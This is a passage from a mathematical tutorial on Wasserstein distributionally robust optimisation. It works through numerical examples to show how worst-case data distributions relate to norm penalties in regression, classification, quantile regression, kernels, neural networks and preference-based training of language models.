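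At ρ = 3 the worst distribution moves each of the five samples as a whole, but at ρ = 2.2 it has to split one. Samples 1, 3 and 4 move to −2 as before, which uses 9 of the 11 units of total distance. Sample 2 uses the remaining 2 units, with half of it moving to −2, at distance 1, and half to 2, at distance 3. The five losses are then 6, 4, 10, 7 and 4, with mean 6.2. If every sample had to move as a whole, as in classical robust optimisation, the highest mean loss would be 6. Allowing samples to split makes the adversary stronger, but it also makes the problem convex.

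A worst-case distribution exists if S is bounded, if p > 1 or if the loss is a single concave function. Otherwise, the solution may have αᵢⱼ = 0 but θᵢⱼ ≠ 0, so a vanishing share of the sample's mass escapes to infinity. Kuhn and colleagues show how to turn such a solution into a sequence of distributions whose expected losses approach the worst case.

### Stress tests

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn propose also using a worst-case distribution after training, to stress-test a chosen model on the most damaging data in the ball.

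In the running example, slopes 1 and 2 both have a training loss of 2. Under the worst distribution for slope 2 at ρ = 3, the mean loss is 6.4 for slope 2 and 4.4 for slope 1. The largest loss under this distribution comes from an output of 6 at an input of −2, whereas the training data has that output at an input of 2. A user who considers such a data point impossible has reason to choose a smaller radius or a smaller S.

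The same method can bound the probability of a large error. Suppose an absolute error of 5 or more counts as a failure, and let the loss be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This loss jumps, but it is still a maximum of concave pieces: the constant 0 and, for each direction of error, a function that equals 1 where the error is at least 5 in that direction and −∞ elsewhere. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that if the norm is one of the two linear kinds above, the worst-case probability of failure is the value of a linear program.

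For slope 2, we can find the answer by hand with a greedy method that Gao and Kleywegt point out, in which the adversary starts with the samples that need to move the least to fail. Sample 4 must move by 1 to reach an error of 5, sample 3 by 1.5, sample 1 by 2.5 and sample 2 by 3. Sample 5 cannot reach it. With ρ = 0.5, the adversary can move the samples a total distance of 2.5, exactly enough to make samples 4 and 3 fail. The worst-case probability of failure is therefore 40%, although no training sample fails. We can use the linear program only to evaluate a fixed model, because choosing w to minimise the failure probability is not a convex problem.

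### Adversaries that can flip labels

In classification, the output is a label, 1 or −1, and cannot move gradually. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues therefore charge a fixed price κ for changing it:

cost = ‖x − x′‖ + κ if the labels differ, and ‖x − x′‖ if they agree

The loss is L(m), where m = y(w·x) is the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right and larger when it is more confident. Flipping the label changes m to −m. If L is convex with a finite Lipschitz modulus lip(L), and the inputs can be anywhere, the DRO problem is

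minimise over w, λ, sᵢ: λρ + (1/N) · Σᵢ sᵢ

subject to L(mᵢ) ≤ sᵢ and L(−mᵢ) − κλ ≤ sᵢ for every i

lip(L) · ‖w‖\_* ≤ λ

The first constraint covers a sample that keeps its label. The second covers a sample whose label the adversary flips, with a penalty of λκ. The third ensures that moving an input never raises the loss by more than the penalty for the move. The program has d + 1 + N variables, and it also covers the logistic loss, which is smooth rather than piecewise affine. If the inputs are confined to a convex set and the loss is piecewise affine, each pair of sample and piece needs two sets of constraints, one for each label.

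Suppose four samples have margins m = 3, 2, 1 and 0, and take the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), which support vector machines use. The losses are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with mean 0.25. Let ‖w‖\_* = 1, κ = 2 and ρ = 0.5, so the total budget across the four samples is 2. If the adversary uses it to move inputs, the mean loss rises to at most 0.75. The same budget allows one label flip instead, and flipping the first label raises that sample's loss from 0 to 4 and the mean to 1.25.

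With the hinge loss, the adversary gains most by flipping the label of the most confidently classified sample. A finite κ therefore discourages confidence so high that a single wrong label would produce a very large loss. Setting κ = ∞ assumes that every recorded label is correct, which Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider untenable in most applications. The second constraint then disappears, and the optimal λ is lip(L) · ‖w‖\_*.

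## When moving the data equals a norm penalty

If labels cannot change and inputs can take any value, the classification program above reduces to minimising the training loss plus ρ · lip(L) · ‖w‖\_*. This is ordinary training with a norm penalty, and the radius ρ sets the penalty's strength. Researchers in robust optimisation had derived versions of this result before anyone applied Wasserstein balls to machine learning.

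### Errors in the data matrix

Write X for the matrix whose rows are the N inputs, and y for the vector of outputs. Least squares minimises the length of the residual vector, ‖y − Xw‖₂. In 1997, El Ghaoui and Lebret supposed that X contains an unknown error matrix Δ, and limited the square root of the sum of its squared entries to c. The worst-case length is then

max over Δ of ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖₂ = ‖y − Xw‖₂ + c‖w‖₂

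Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, limit the errors in each feature separately. The errors in feature j form a column δⱼ of length at most cⱼ, which suits features that come from noisy preprocessing of known accuracy. The worst-case length becomes

‖y − Xw‖₂ + Σⱼ cⱼ|wⱼ|

The errors change the residual vector by −Σⱼ wⱼδⱼ, whose length is at most Σⱼ cⱼ|wⱼ|. They can lengthen the residual vector by this full amount, because each δⱼ can point along it or directly against it, depending on the sign of wⱼ.

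If all the cⱼ are equal, the penalty is a multiple of ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. The Lasso, a regression method popular for setting many weights to exactly zero, uses the same penalty. It usually adds the penalty to the squared length, but the two versions have the same solutions once we adjust the penalty's strength. Xu and colleagues interpret the zeros to mean that, essentially, a feature gets a nonzero weight only if it is relevant under every allowed error.

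Other limits on the errors give other penalties. If a norm of the column lengths is at most c, the penalty is c times the dual of that norm, so every norm penalty corresponds to some assumption about errors. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) derives the elastic net, which combines the Lasso and ridge penalties, from two error matrices, one limited feature by feature and the other as a whole. A robust interpretation is therefore a reason to use a particular penalty only if the errors it assumes resemble those in the data.

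*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) lets the inputs move by a total distance of at most c. Earlier robust classifiers were overly cautious because they gave each sample its own limit, so all samples could make their worst moves at once. With a shared limit, the worst-case total hinge loss is the total hinge loss plus c‖w‖\_*, provided that no linear classifier separates the two classes in the training set. Every linear classifier then misclassifies at least one sample, and moving that sample in the worst direction raises its loss at rate ‖w‖\_* from the start.

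The formula can fail for separable data. For a single sample with margin 3, ‖w‖\_* = 1 and c = 1, the worst move lowers the margin to 2. The hinge loss is still 0 there, but the formula gives 1. With Wasserstein balls, the formula holds even for separable data, because a fraction of a sample's probability mass can move on its own.

### Part of one sample, moved very far

Let the loss be a convex function L of the margin or the residual, with a finite Lipschitz modulus lip(L). Suppose that p = 1, inputs can be anywhere and κ = ∞, so that outputs cannot change. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that for a linear model

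worst-case loss = training loss + ρ · lip(L) · ‖w‖\_*

We first show that the worst-case expected loss is at most the average loss on the samples plus the norm penalty. For any distribution in the ball, there is a transport plan that moves the samples onto it over an average distance of at most ρ. Moving xᵢ to x changes the prediction by w·(x − xᵢ), which is at most ‖w‖\_* · ‖x − xᵢ‖ by the definition of the dual norm. The loss changes by at most lip(L) times this bound. Averaging over all moves, the expected loss rises by at most ρ · lip(L) · ‖w‖\_*. This half of the proof does not need L to be convex.

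To show that the adversary can get arbitrarily close to the bound, take a share γ of the first sample and move it a distance of ρN/γ. The mass is γ/N, so the average distance over all the data is exactly ρ. Choose the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, and write D = ρN‖w‖\_*/γ for the change in the prediction. The expected loss rises by

ρ‖w‖\_* · (rise in L over a distance D) / D

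As γ shrinks, D grows without limit. A convex function is steepest towards one of its two ends, so if the adversary moves the data towards that end, the fraction approaches lip(L).

Suppose the running example, with slope 2, uses the Huber loss, which is e²/2 for residuals e between −1 and 1 and |e| − 1/2 beyond. A radius of 0.1 allows the five samples to move a total distance of 0.5. Sample 1 has residual 0. If all of it moves by 0.5, its residual becomes 1 and its loss 0.5, which raises the mean loss by 0.1. If instead a tenth of it moves by 5, that part has residual 10 and loss 9.5, and the mean rises by 0.19. Moving still smaller shares proportionally farther brings the rise closer to its limit of 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2.

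Sample 5 reaches this limit without splitting, because its residual of 4 is already on the steepest part of the loss. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that moving whole samples is always enough if, for every w, some sample is on the steepest part. This condition generalises the requirement that the data are not separable. The logistic loss never satisfies the general condition, because it approaches its steepest slope without reaching it. When the condition fails, they know of no generally efficient way to compute the worst case over whole-sample moves, whereas the Wasserstein problem is still a convex program.

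The formula covers many standard losses. In the table, m is the margin and e = y − w·x is the residual.

| Loss | Formula | lip(L) |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)), where the base e is Euler's number | 1 |
| ε-insensitive | max(0, \|e\| − ε) | 1 |
| Huber, threshold δ | e²/2 if \|e\| ≤ δ, otherwise δ(\|e\| − δ/2) | δ |
| Pinball, level τ | τe if e ≥ 0, otherwise (1 − τ)\|e\| | max(τ, 1 − τ) |

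Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference And Applications to Machine Learning*, also prove the hinge and logistic cases.

For the absolute loss at slope 2, the worst-case loss at ρ = 0.1 is 2 + 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 2.2. Training with this penalty breaks the tie between slopes 1 and 2 in favour of slope 1, where the worst-case loss is 2.1. The variance penalty of the χ² ball led to a slope of 1.5 instead. Between slopes 0 and 1, the training loss falls by 0.4 per unit of slope, so once ρ exceeds 0.4, the penalty outweighs the better fit and the slope drops to 0.

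### What the transport cost decides

As noted earlier, the norm on the data fixes the norm on the parameters. For w = (3, −4) and a loss with modulus 1, three common choices give these penalties:

| Distance between inputs | Penalty | Value at w = (3, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any feature | ρ times the sum of absolute weights (1-norm) | 7ρ |
| Euclidean distance | ρ times the Euclidean length of w (2-norm) | 5ρ |
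| Sum of absolute changes | ρ times the largest absolute weight | 4ρ |

When the limit applies only to the largest change in any feature, the adversary can change every feature by the full amount, so every weight adds to the penalty. Raising a weight from 0 to a small value adds ρ per unit to the penalty, and the weight stays at 0 unless the feature improves the fit by more than that. With the 2-norm, a small additional weight adds almost nothing to the penalty if other weights are already large, so exact zeros are rare.

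The formula never produces the squared 2-norm, which is the more common penalty in practice. However, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that, for every radius, some weight on the squared norm gives the same solution. That weight generally depends on the data, so it cannot be interpreted directly as a distance.

All of these classical penalties assume κ = ∞, so they treat the outputs as certain. In regression, a finite κ replaces ‖w‖\_* in the penalty with

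max(‖w‖\_*, 1/κ)

because one unit of the budget can change a prediction by ‖w‖\_* or an output by 1/κ, and the adversary does whichever is larger. Shrinking the weights below the point where ‖w‖\_* = 1/κ brings no further benefit. With κ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for every slope between −2 and 2, so slopes 1 and 2 tie again. In classification, a finite κ gives the program with label flips, which is not a simple norm penalty.

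### Squared loss

On unbounded data, p must be at least 2 for the squared loss. With p = 1 in the running example, moving a share γ of sample 1 by 0.5/γ gives that share a squared residual of 1/γ² and adds 1/(5γ) to the mean loss. This increase grows without limit as γ shrinks. Only slope 0 has a finite worst case, so DRO would always choose it.

With p = 2, moving far costs as much as it gains, and the worst case is finite:

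worst-case loss = ( √(mean squared residual) + ρ‖w‖\_* )²

By the triangle inequality, the root mean square of the new residuals is at most that of the old ones plus that of the changes, which is at most ρ‖w‖\_*. The bound is reached when each sample moves in proportion to its residual, which multiplies all residuals by the same factor. For slope 2 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is about 1.08, and the worst-case loss is (√6 + 0.2)² ≈ 7.02, compared with a training loss of 6.

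Minimising this expression is the same as minimising its square root, which is the root mean squared residual plus ρ‖w‖\_*. If the distance between inputs is the largest change in any feature, this is the square-root Lasso. Statisticians proposed that method in 2011 because they could set its penalty without knowing how noisy the outputs are. Blanchet and colleagues showed that it is equivalent to DRO. They find that if outputs can move as well, the penalty becomes a norm of the longer vector (−w, 1), and they set κ = ∞ to recover the standard method exactly.

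With Euclidean distances, the formula is a rescaled version of El Ghaoui and Lebret's. If their limit on the error matrix is c = ρ√N, the inputs move a mean squared distance of at most ρ², which is the 2-Wasserstein budget for whole samples.

With p = ∞, no input may move further than ρ, so each sample has its own budget and the worst-case loss is

(1/N) · Σᵢ (|eᵢ| + ρ‖w‖\_*)²

The p = ∞ case is adversarial training, which fits a model to inputs that an adversary has perturbed by up to a fixed amount. For both p = ∞ and p = 2, expanding the square shows that the worst case is the mean squared residual, plus 2ρ‖w‖\_* times an average residual size, plus ρ²‖w‖\_*². That average is the mean absolute residual for p = ∞ and the root mean squared residual for p = 2. In the example, the two averages are 2 and √6, so the worst case for p = ∞ is 6 + 0.8 + 0.04 = 6.84.

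### A budget for each sample

In September 2026, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, showed that these are two cases of one formula. For every p from 2 to ∞, with κ = ∞,

worst-case loss = max over t of (1/N) · Σᵢ (|eᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖\_*)²

subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 and (1/N) · Σᵢ tᵢ^p ≤ ρ^p

where tᵢ is the distance sample i moves. For p = ∞ the constraint is tᵢ ≤ ρ. For finite p, the derivation has four steps:

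1. Start from the Wasserstein dual, in which sample i contributes the largest value over x of (yᵢ − w·x)² − λ‖x − xᵢ‖^p.
2. Split each move into a distance t and a direction. The best direction changes the residual by t‖w‖\_* away from zero, so the maximum over x becomes a maximum of (|eᵢ| + t‖w‖\_*)² − λt^p over the single number t.
3. Replace t^p with a new variable ν. The squared residual becomes eᵢ² + 2|eᵢ|‖w‖\_* · ν^(1/p) + ‖w‖\_*² · ν^(2/p). For p ≥ 2 neither exponent exceeds 1, so this is concave in ν.
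4. In the new variables, the problem over t maximises a concave function under a linear budget. Strong duality therefore holds, and its dual is the problem from step 2.

The concavity in step 3 also explains why the adversary gains nothing by splitting a sample. If two parts of a sample move different distances, moving the whole sample a single distance at the same total transport cost raises the loss at least as much. Previous work had shown that the formula is a lower bound on the worst case, but not that it equals the worst case for every p in this range.

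In the running example with slope 2 and ρ = 0.1, the worst moves are as follows.

| | Residual | Distance, p = 2 | Distance, p = 4 | Distance, p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.1 |
| Sample 2 | 1 | 0.041 | 0.079 | 0.1 |
| Sample 3 | 2 | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.1 |
| Sample 4 | 3 | 0.122 | 0.111 | 0.1 |
| Sample 5 | 4 | 0.163 | 0.122 | 0.1 |
| Worst-case loss | | 7.02 | 6.91 | 6.84 |

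A smaller p lets the adversary concentrate on the samples with the largest residuals. The choice of p makes little difference to the trained model here, since the slope falls from 1.5 under least squares to about 1.38 for p = 2 and 1.39 for p = ∞.

At large radii the choice of p matters more. Stefansson and colleagues show that setting all weights to 0 is optimal exactly when

ρ ≥ ‖Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ‖ / ( N^(1/p) · (Σᵢ |yᵢ|^q)^(1/q) )

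where q is the number with 1/p + 1/q = 1. In the running example, the threshold is 0.95 for p = 2 and 1.25 for p = ∞. At very small radii, a model with more parameters than samples can continue to fit the training data exactly. Among all exact fits, DRO then selects one with the smallest dual norm.

The worst-case loss is convex in w for every p. For p = 2 and p = ∞, minimising it becomes a second-order cone program if the dual norm is one of the three above. For p between 2 and ∞, the paper gives an algorithm that repeatedly finds the worst distances tᵢ, updates a set of weights by formula, and solves a weighted ridge regression. The paper also derives error rates for the whole family, which are relevant to choosing the radius.

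### Where exact equivalence ends

These formulas require a linear model, whose loss is most sensitive to the same direction of movement at every input. For nonlinear models, the penalty involves the gradients at each sample and is usually only approximate. Even for linear models, the equivalence can fail for other values of p.

For the earlier single sample with margin 3, suppose the loss is the hinge loss, ‖w‖\_* = 1 and ρ = 1. With p = 1, the worst-case loss is 1, which the adversary approaches by moving ever smaller shares of the sample ever further. With p = 2, the adversary can move a share γ a distance of at most 1/√γ. The best choice is to move a sixteenth of the sample a distance of 4, where its hinge loss is 2, so the worst-case loss is only 1/8. With p = 2, the increase in loss therefore depends on where the sample is, so a penalty on w alone cannot reproduce it.

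Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, determine exactly which convex losses avoid this problem when p > 1. They require DRO to have the same optimal value as minimising the expected loss under the nominal distribution plus C · ρ · ‖w‖\_*, with a single constant C for every nominal distribution, radius and set of candidate models. Only linear functions and shifted or rescaled versions of the absolute value meet this requirement. Their slope has the same size everywhere, so the adversary reaches the upper bound by moving every sample a distance of ρ, which every p allows. The worst-case absolute loss in the running example is therefore 2.2 for every p.

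A second form of equivalence covers losses that grow faster. If the loss is ℓ^p, where p matches the order of the Wasserstein ball, then for some functions ℓ

worst-case loss = ( (E[ℓ^p])^(1/p) + ρ‖w‖\_* )^p

where the expectation is under the nominal distribution. Wu and colleagues prove this for four shapes of ℓ: max(0, z − a), max(0, a − z), max(0, |z − a| − b) with b ≥ 0, and |z − a| + b with b > 0. The squared loss and the squared hinge loss with p = 2 are both included. For whole-number p, they also prove that no other nonnegative, convex ℓ with a finite Lipschitz modulus satisfies the formula, apart from multiples of these four.

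The same paper extends the equivalence to the conditional value-at-risk, the mean loss over the worst fraction α of samples. With p = 1 and the absolute loss of a linear model, the penalty is ρ‖w‖\_*/α, because the adversary can use the whole budget to move the worst samples. For the worst 40% in the running example, the conditional value-at-risk rises from 3.5 to 3.5 + 0.2/0.4 = 4.

### Quantile regression

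Quantile regression uses the pinball loss to predict a quantile of an output, such as the level it will stay below 90% of the time. The newsvendor's best order is likewise a quantile of demand. The pinball loss has different slopes on its two sides except at the median (τ = 1/2), so for p > 1 the result of Wu and colleagues rules out a simple additive penalty at fixed parameters.

In March 2026, Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, found that the penalty returns once the model has an intercept s and we minimise over it. Outputs can move here as well, so the penalty contains the dual norm of (w, −1). For every w,

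min over s of the worst-case loss = min over s of the training loss + c · ρ · ‖(w, −1)‖\_*

The constant c depends only on the level τ and on p. It is max(τ, 1 − τ) for p = 1 and 2τ(1 − τ) for p = ∞. In between,

c = ( τ^q(1 − τ) + τ(1 − τ)^q )^(1/q)

which for p = 2 is √(τ(1 − τ)). At τ = 0.9, c falls from 0.9 for p = 1 to 0.3 for p = 2 and 0.18 for p = ∞.

The mechanism is easiest to see for p = ∞. Let h = ρ‖(w, −1)‖\_* be the furthest any residual can move. The worst pinball loss of a residual e is the larger of τ(e + h) and (1 − τ)(h − e). This equals the ordinary pinball loss at e + (2τ − 1)h, plus the constant 2τ(1 − τ)h. The intercept can cancel the shift (2τ − 1)h because it is the same for all samples, and the constant becomes the penalty.

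As a result, DRO and penalised quantile regression have the same slopes and the same optimal value, but different intercepts. If s̄ is the intercept of the penalised problem, then for p > 1 the robust intercept is

s = s̄ + (h/q) · (τ^q − (1 − τ)^q) · c^(1−q)

The correction is zero for p = 1. At τ = 0.9, it is (4/3)h for p = 2 and 0.8h for p = ∞. The worst-case distribution for p = 2 raises the top tenth of the residuals by 3h and lowers the rest by h/3.

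For the five residuals 0 to 4, the ordinary intercept at τ = 0.9 is 4, with a mean pinball loss of 0.2. Suppose p = ∞ and each residual can move by up to h = 0.2. Keeping the intercept at 4 gives a worst-case loss of 0.252. Raising it to 4.16 lowers the worst-case loss to 0.236, which is the original loss of 0.2 plus 0.18h.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that this property is unique to the pinball loss. Let p > 1, and let V be the smallest expected value of a convex loss ℓ(z − s) over all s, where z is a single random number. Suppose the worst case of V over a ball of radius ρ equals V under the nominal distribution plus Cρ, where the constant C > 0 is the same for every nominal distribution and every radius. Then ℓ must be a pinball loss, up to shifts and positive rescaling. This includes the absolute loss, which is twice the pinball loss with τ = 1/2. The theorem concerns only this additive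 form, so it does not conflict with the square-root Lasso, where the penalty is inside the square.

The intercept correction also fixes a problem with an earlier model by Qi and co-authors, who estimate the slopes by least squares and then apply DRO with p = 1 to the intercept alone. Because the slopes are already fixed, the penalty is constant, and the intercept is the ordinary sample quantile for any radius. With p > 1, the radius does affect the intercept.

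In a simulation with 30 features, Gaussian noise and τ = 0.9, Zhang and colleagues compared DRO at p = 2 with quantile regression with the same penalty but no intercept correction. Over 100 runs with 50 or 100 training samples, DRO had a lower test loss, both at the best radius and across radii generally. With 200 samples the gap was smaller, but DRO's average loss was still lower. With ρ = 1/√N, they also compared the fitted intercepts with the true 90% quantile of the noise, 6.41.

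| Training samples | No penalty | Penalty only | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 4.44 | 7.21 |
| 100 | 5.11 | 5.40 | 7.63 |
| 200 | 6.00 | 6.12 | 7.73 |

The robust intercept is too high in every row, and with 200 samples it is much further from the true value than the penalised one. It can still predict better, for two reasons. At τ = 0.9, the loss for predicting one unit too low is nine times the loss for predicting one unit too high. Errors in the fitted slopes also spread the residuals on new data more widely than noise alone would, so the intercept that covers 90% of new outputs is above 6.41.

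The correction helps only in some cases. For τ above 1/2, the paper shows that raising the intercept lowers the test loss if the fraction of new outputs covered stays below τ throughout the increase. If the penalised intercept already covers that fraction, raising it cannot improve the predictions. The experiments did not include the obvious alternative of keeping the penalised slopes and choosing the intercept on held-out data.

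## Kernels, neural networks and language models

For a nonlinear model and a small Wasserstein radius, the gradients of the loss at the samples give an approximate penalty.

### The gradient penalty

Let gᵢ be the dual norm of the gradient of ℓ at zᵢ. This gradient measures how the loss changes as the data point moves while w stays fixed, whereas training algorithms follow the gradient in w. Moving sample i a short distance tᵢ in its worst direction raises its loss by about gᵢtᵢ. The adversary's problem is therefore approximately

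maximise over tᵢ ≥ 0: (1/N) · Σᵢ gᵢtᵢ

subject to (1/N) · Σᵢ tᵢ^p ≤ ρ^p

For p > 1, let q be the number with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality gives the maximum, which the adversary attains by moving each sample a distance proportional to gᵢ^(q−1). The result is

worst-case loss = training loss + ρ · ( (1/N) · Σᵢ gᵢ^q )^(1/q) + terms smaller than ρ

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, prove this for a fixed model as samples accumulate and the radius shrinks to zero. They assume that data points can lie anywhere in the space and that the loss is differentiable in z. The gradient must also not change too abruptly: for some exponent a with 0 < a ≤ 1 and some function h,

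‖∇ℓ(z) − ∇ℓ(z′)‖\_* ≤ h(z′) · ‖z − z′‖^a for all z and z′

Here p must be at least a + 1, and h^(p/(p−a−1)) must have a finite mean under the true distribution. If p = a + 1, h must instead be bounded. The theorem as stated does not cover networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, because these networks are not differentiable everywhere.

If the gradient changes by at most H per unit of distance and p ≥ 2, the error is at most Hρ²/2. In the running example with slope 2, the squared loss and fixed outputs, the values of gᵢ are 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16. For p = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × √96 ≈ 0.98, which gives a worst-case loss of 6.98. The exact value is 7.02, so the error is 0.04, which equals the bound because H = 8 here.

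For the logistic loss of a linear model, gᵢ is ‖w‖\_* times the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. With margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, these probabilities are about 0.05, 0.12, 0.27 and 0.5. If ‖w‖\_* = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.029 for p = 2, compared with 0.1 for p = 1. Samples that the model classifies confidently add little to the p = 2 penalty, because the constraint keeps the adversary from moving them far enough to raise the loss much.

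A gradient describes the loss only near the sample. For the loss 1 − cos(10z) with a single sample at 0, p = ∞ and ρ = 0.3, the gradient at the sample is zero. The first-order penalty is therefore zero, but the loss at z = 0.3 is 1.99.

Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023), in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove an upper bound that also penalises higher derivatives of the loss, under regularity conditions. A Taylor expansion shows where such terms come from. Let hᵢ be the norm of the second derivative at sample i, and suppose the second derivative changes by at most T per unit of distance. For p ≥ 3 and s = p/(p − 2),

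worst-case loss ≤ training loss + ρ · ( (1/N) · Σᵢ gᵢ^q )^(1/q) + (ρ²/2) · ( (1/N) · Σᵢ hᵢ^s )^(1/s) + Tρ³/6

This holds at any radius, but it can be far too high. In the cosine example it gives 0 + 4.5 + 4.5 = 9.

### Adversarial examples

For p = ∞ (adversarial training), the first-order penalty is ρ times the average gradient norm. If distance is the largest change in any feature, the adversary changes every feature by ρ, up or down according to the sign of its partial derivative. For p = 2, the penalty is ρ times the root mean square of the gradient norms. Gao and colleagues note that researchers had already used both penalties as heuristics, the second in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces artificial data and another tries to distinguish them from real data.

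The worst distribution for a trained classifier consists of adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Shafiee and colleagues compare this distribution with the one an adversary would choose before training, knowing that the user would then train the best model for it. In their image experiments, altered images from the first distribution fooled only the algorithm, while those from the second could also fool a person.

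### Kernels keep the problem convex

A kernel method replaces each input x with a feature vector Φ(x), often with infinitely many coordinates, and fits a linear model to the features. The kernel k(x, x′) is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′). A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where ‖x − x′‖ is the Euclidean distance. The prediction f(x) is the inner product of Φ(x) with a vector of weights, and ‖f‖ is the length of that vector.

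The worst case over a ball of input distributions is hard to compute in general because f is nonlinear in x. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues instead let the adversary move the feature vectors, in which the model is linear. For classification with p = 1, κ = ∞ and a convex loss with a finite Lipschitz modulus, the worst-case loss over this feature ball is

training loss + ρ · lip(L) · ‖f‖

If κ is finite, the earlier program with label flips applies, with ‖f‖ replacing ‖w‖\_*. In regression, if the distance is Euclidean over features and outputs together, the penalty is ρ · lip(L) · √(‖f‖² + 1).

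Although f can have infinitely many weights, training needs only N unknowns. Any part of the weight vector orthogonal to all the training features leaves the training predictions unchanged and only increases ‖f‖, so we can drop it. There is then an optimal f of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ βᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

Let K be the matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The training predictions are the entries of Kβ, and ‖f‖ = √(βᵀKβ). The loss and the penalty are convex in β, so minimising their sum is a finite-dimensional convex program. With 1,000 samples, the program has 1,000 coefficients βᵢ regardless of the number of input features, but K has a million entries.

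The feature ball gives only an upper bound for the original problem, because it contains distributions that no distribution of inputs can produce. Suppose moving an input by t moves its features by at most G(t), where G is smooth and concave with G(0) = 0 and a slope of at least 1. The optimal value over an input ball of radius ρ is then at most the optimal value over a feature ball of radius G(ρ) for classification, or √2 · G(ρ) for regression. The Gaussian kernel allows G(t) = max(√(2γ), 1) · t, so in classification with γ = 2, an input radius of 0.1 becomes a feature radius of 0.2. Polynomial kernels of degree 2 or more need bounded inputs.

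This bound can be loose. With a Gaussian kernel, all feature vectors have length 1, and any two are less than √2 apart. But the full norm penalty for the logistic loss comes from moving a tiny share of the mass very far in feature space, to points that are not the feature vector of any input.

Allowing samples to split is especially important here. Gaussian features always make the two training classes separable, and when the classes are separable, the norm penalty can fail if each sample must move as a whole.

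### Layer norms bound the worst case for neural networks

A neural network learns its features as well as the weights on them. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W_m and then applies a fixed nonlinear function. The operator norm ‖W_m‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the nonlinear functions have Lipschitz modulus 1, as ReLU does for Euclidean length, moving the network's input by one unit moves its output by at most the product of the layers' norms. The first half of the proof for linear models then gives, for p = 1 and κ = ∞,

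worst-case loss ≤ training loss + ρ · lip(L) · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_M‖

For finite κ, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues replace the product with the larger of the product and c/κ. In regression, c is 1. In classification, c is the larger of 1 and twice the largest output any network in the class can produce.

The second half of the proof fails because the layers may not all stretch the same movement. For example, suppose a network with one input computes max(0, x) twice and subtracts one copy from the other. Its output is always zero, so moving inputs never changes the loss. Yet both layers have norm √2, so the penalty is 2ρ for a loss with Lipschitz modulus 1. Replacing the product of the layer norms with the network's exact Lipschitz modulus would tighten the bound, but computing that modulus is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks.

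The product is not convex in the weights. For κ = ∞, the same paper derives another upper bound on the DRO problem's optimal value, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the layers' norms. This penalty is convex, but the training loss is not. For example, if a two-layer network predicts uvx and the only sample has x = 1 and y = 1, the squared loss is 0 at (u, v) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but 1 at their midpoint (0, 0).

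For a neural network, the DRO problem is therefore not convex in the parameters, so the polynomial-time guarantee no longer holds. Gradient descent can still train the network, but it may stop at a poor solution.

With a divergence set, we can still find the worst weights exactly, since they depend only on the N losses. A Wasserstein ball requires maximising a function of the input that is generally not concave, so training algorithms usually approximate the maximum with a few steps of gradient ascent.

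### The worst case over groups

Group DRO, which Sagawa and co-authors introduced in 2020, reweights whole groups of samples. The groups might be hospitals or dialects. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, write it as

minimise over w: max over ω in Ω of Σ_g ω_g · L_g(w)

where L_g is the expected loss in group g and Ω is a set of group weights that sum to 1. If Ω contains all such weights, the worst case is the highest loss of any group. An adversary who must weight a whole group cannot put all the weight on one mislabelled sample. The method protects against changes in the groups' proportions, but not against changes within a group.

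A worst case over groups does not regularise a network that fits every training sample. If all N losses are zero, every weighted average of the group losses is zero, and so is the variance penalty from a χ² ball. Many networks can fit the same samples, and the objective is zero for all of them, even if some do much worse than others on new data from a rare group. The group weights matter only if something else prevents the exact fit, such as a penalty on the network's weights or early stopping.

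Moving the inputs can still raise the loss of a network that fits the training data exactly. With the squared loss, the first-order penalty is zero because the loss has zero gradient at an exact fit. For p = ∞, the worst-case loss is then about ρ² times the average squared gradient norm of the prediction, so minimising it favours networks whose predictions change slowly near the samples.

### Unreliable preferences

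Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled as preferred. Each response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to that under a fixed reference model. The margin m is the preferred response's score minus the other's, and the loss is the logistic loss of m.

Suppose each label may be wrong with probability at most r. Flipping a label changes m to −m and raises the loss by exactly m, so the worst-case loss is

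log(1 + e^(−m)) + r · max(m, 0)

Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as m grows. Jian and Yang show that for r below 1/2, the penalised loss is lowest at m = log((1 − r)/r). For r = 0.1, this value is about 2.2, and the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 90%. The formula is exact for any language model because it depends on the model only through m.

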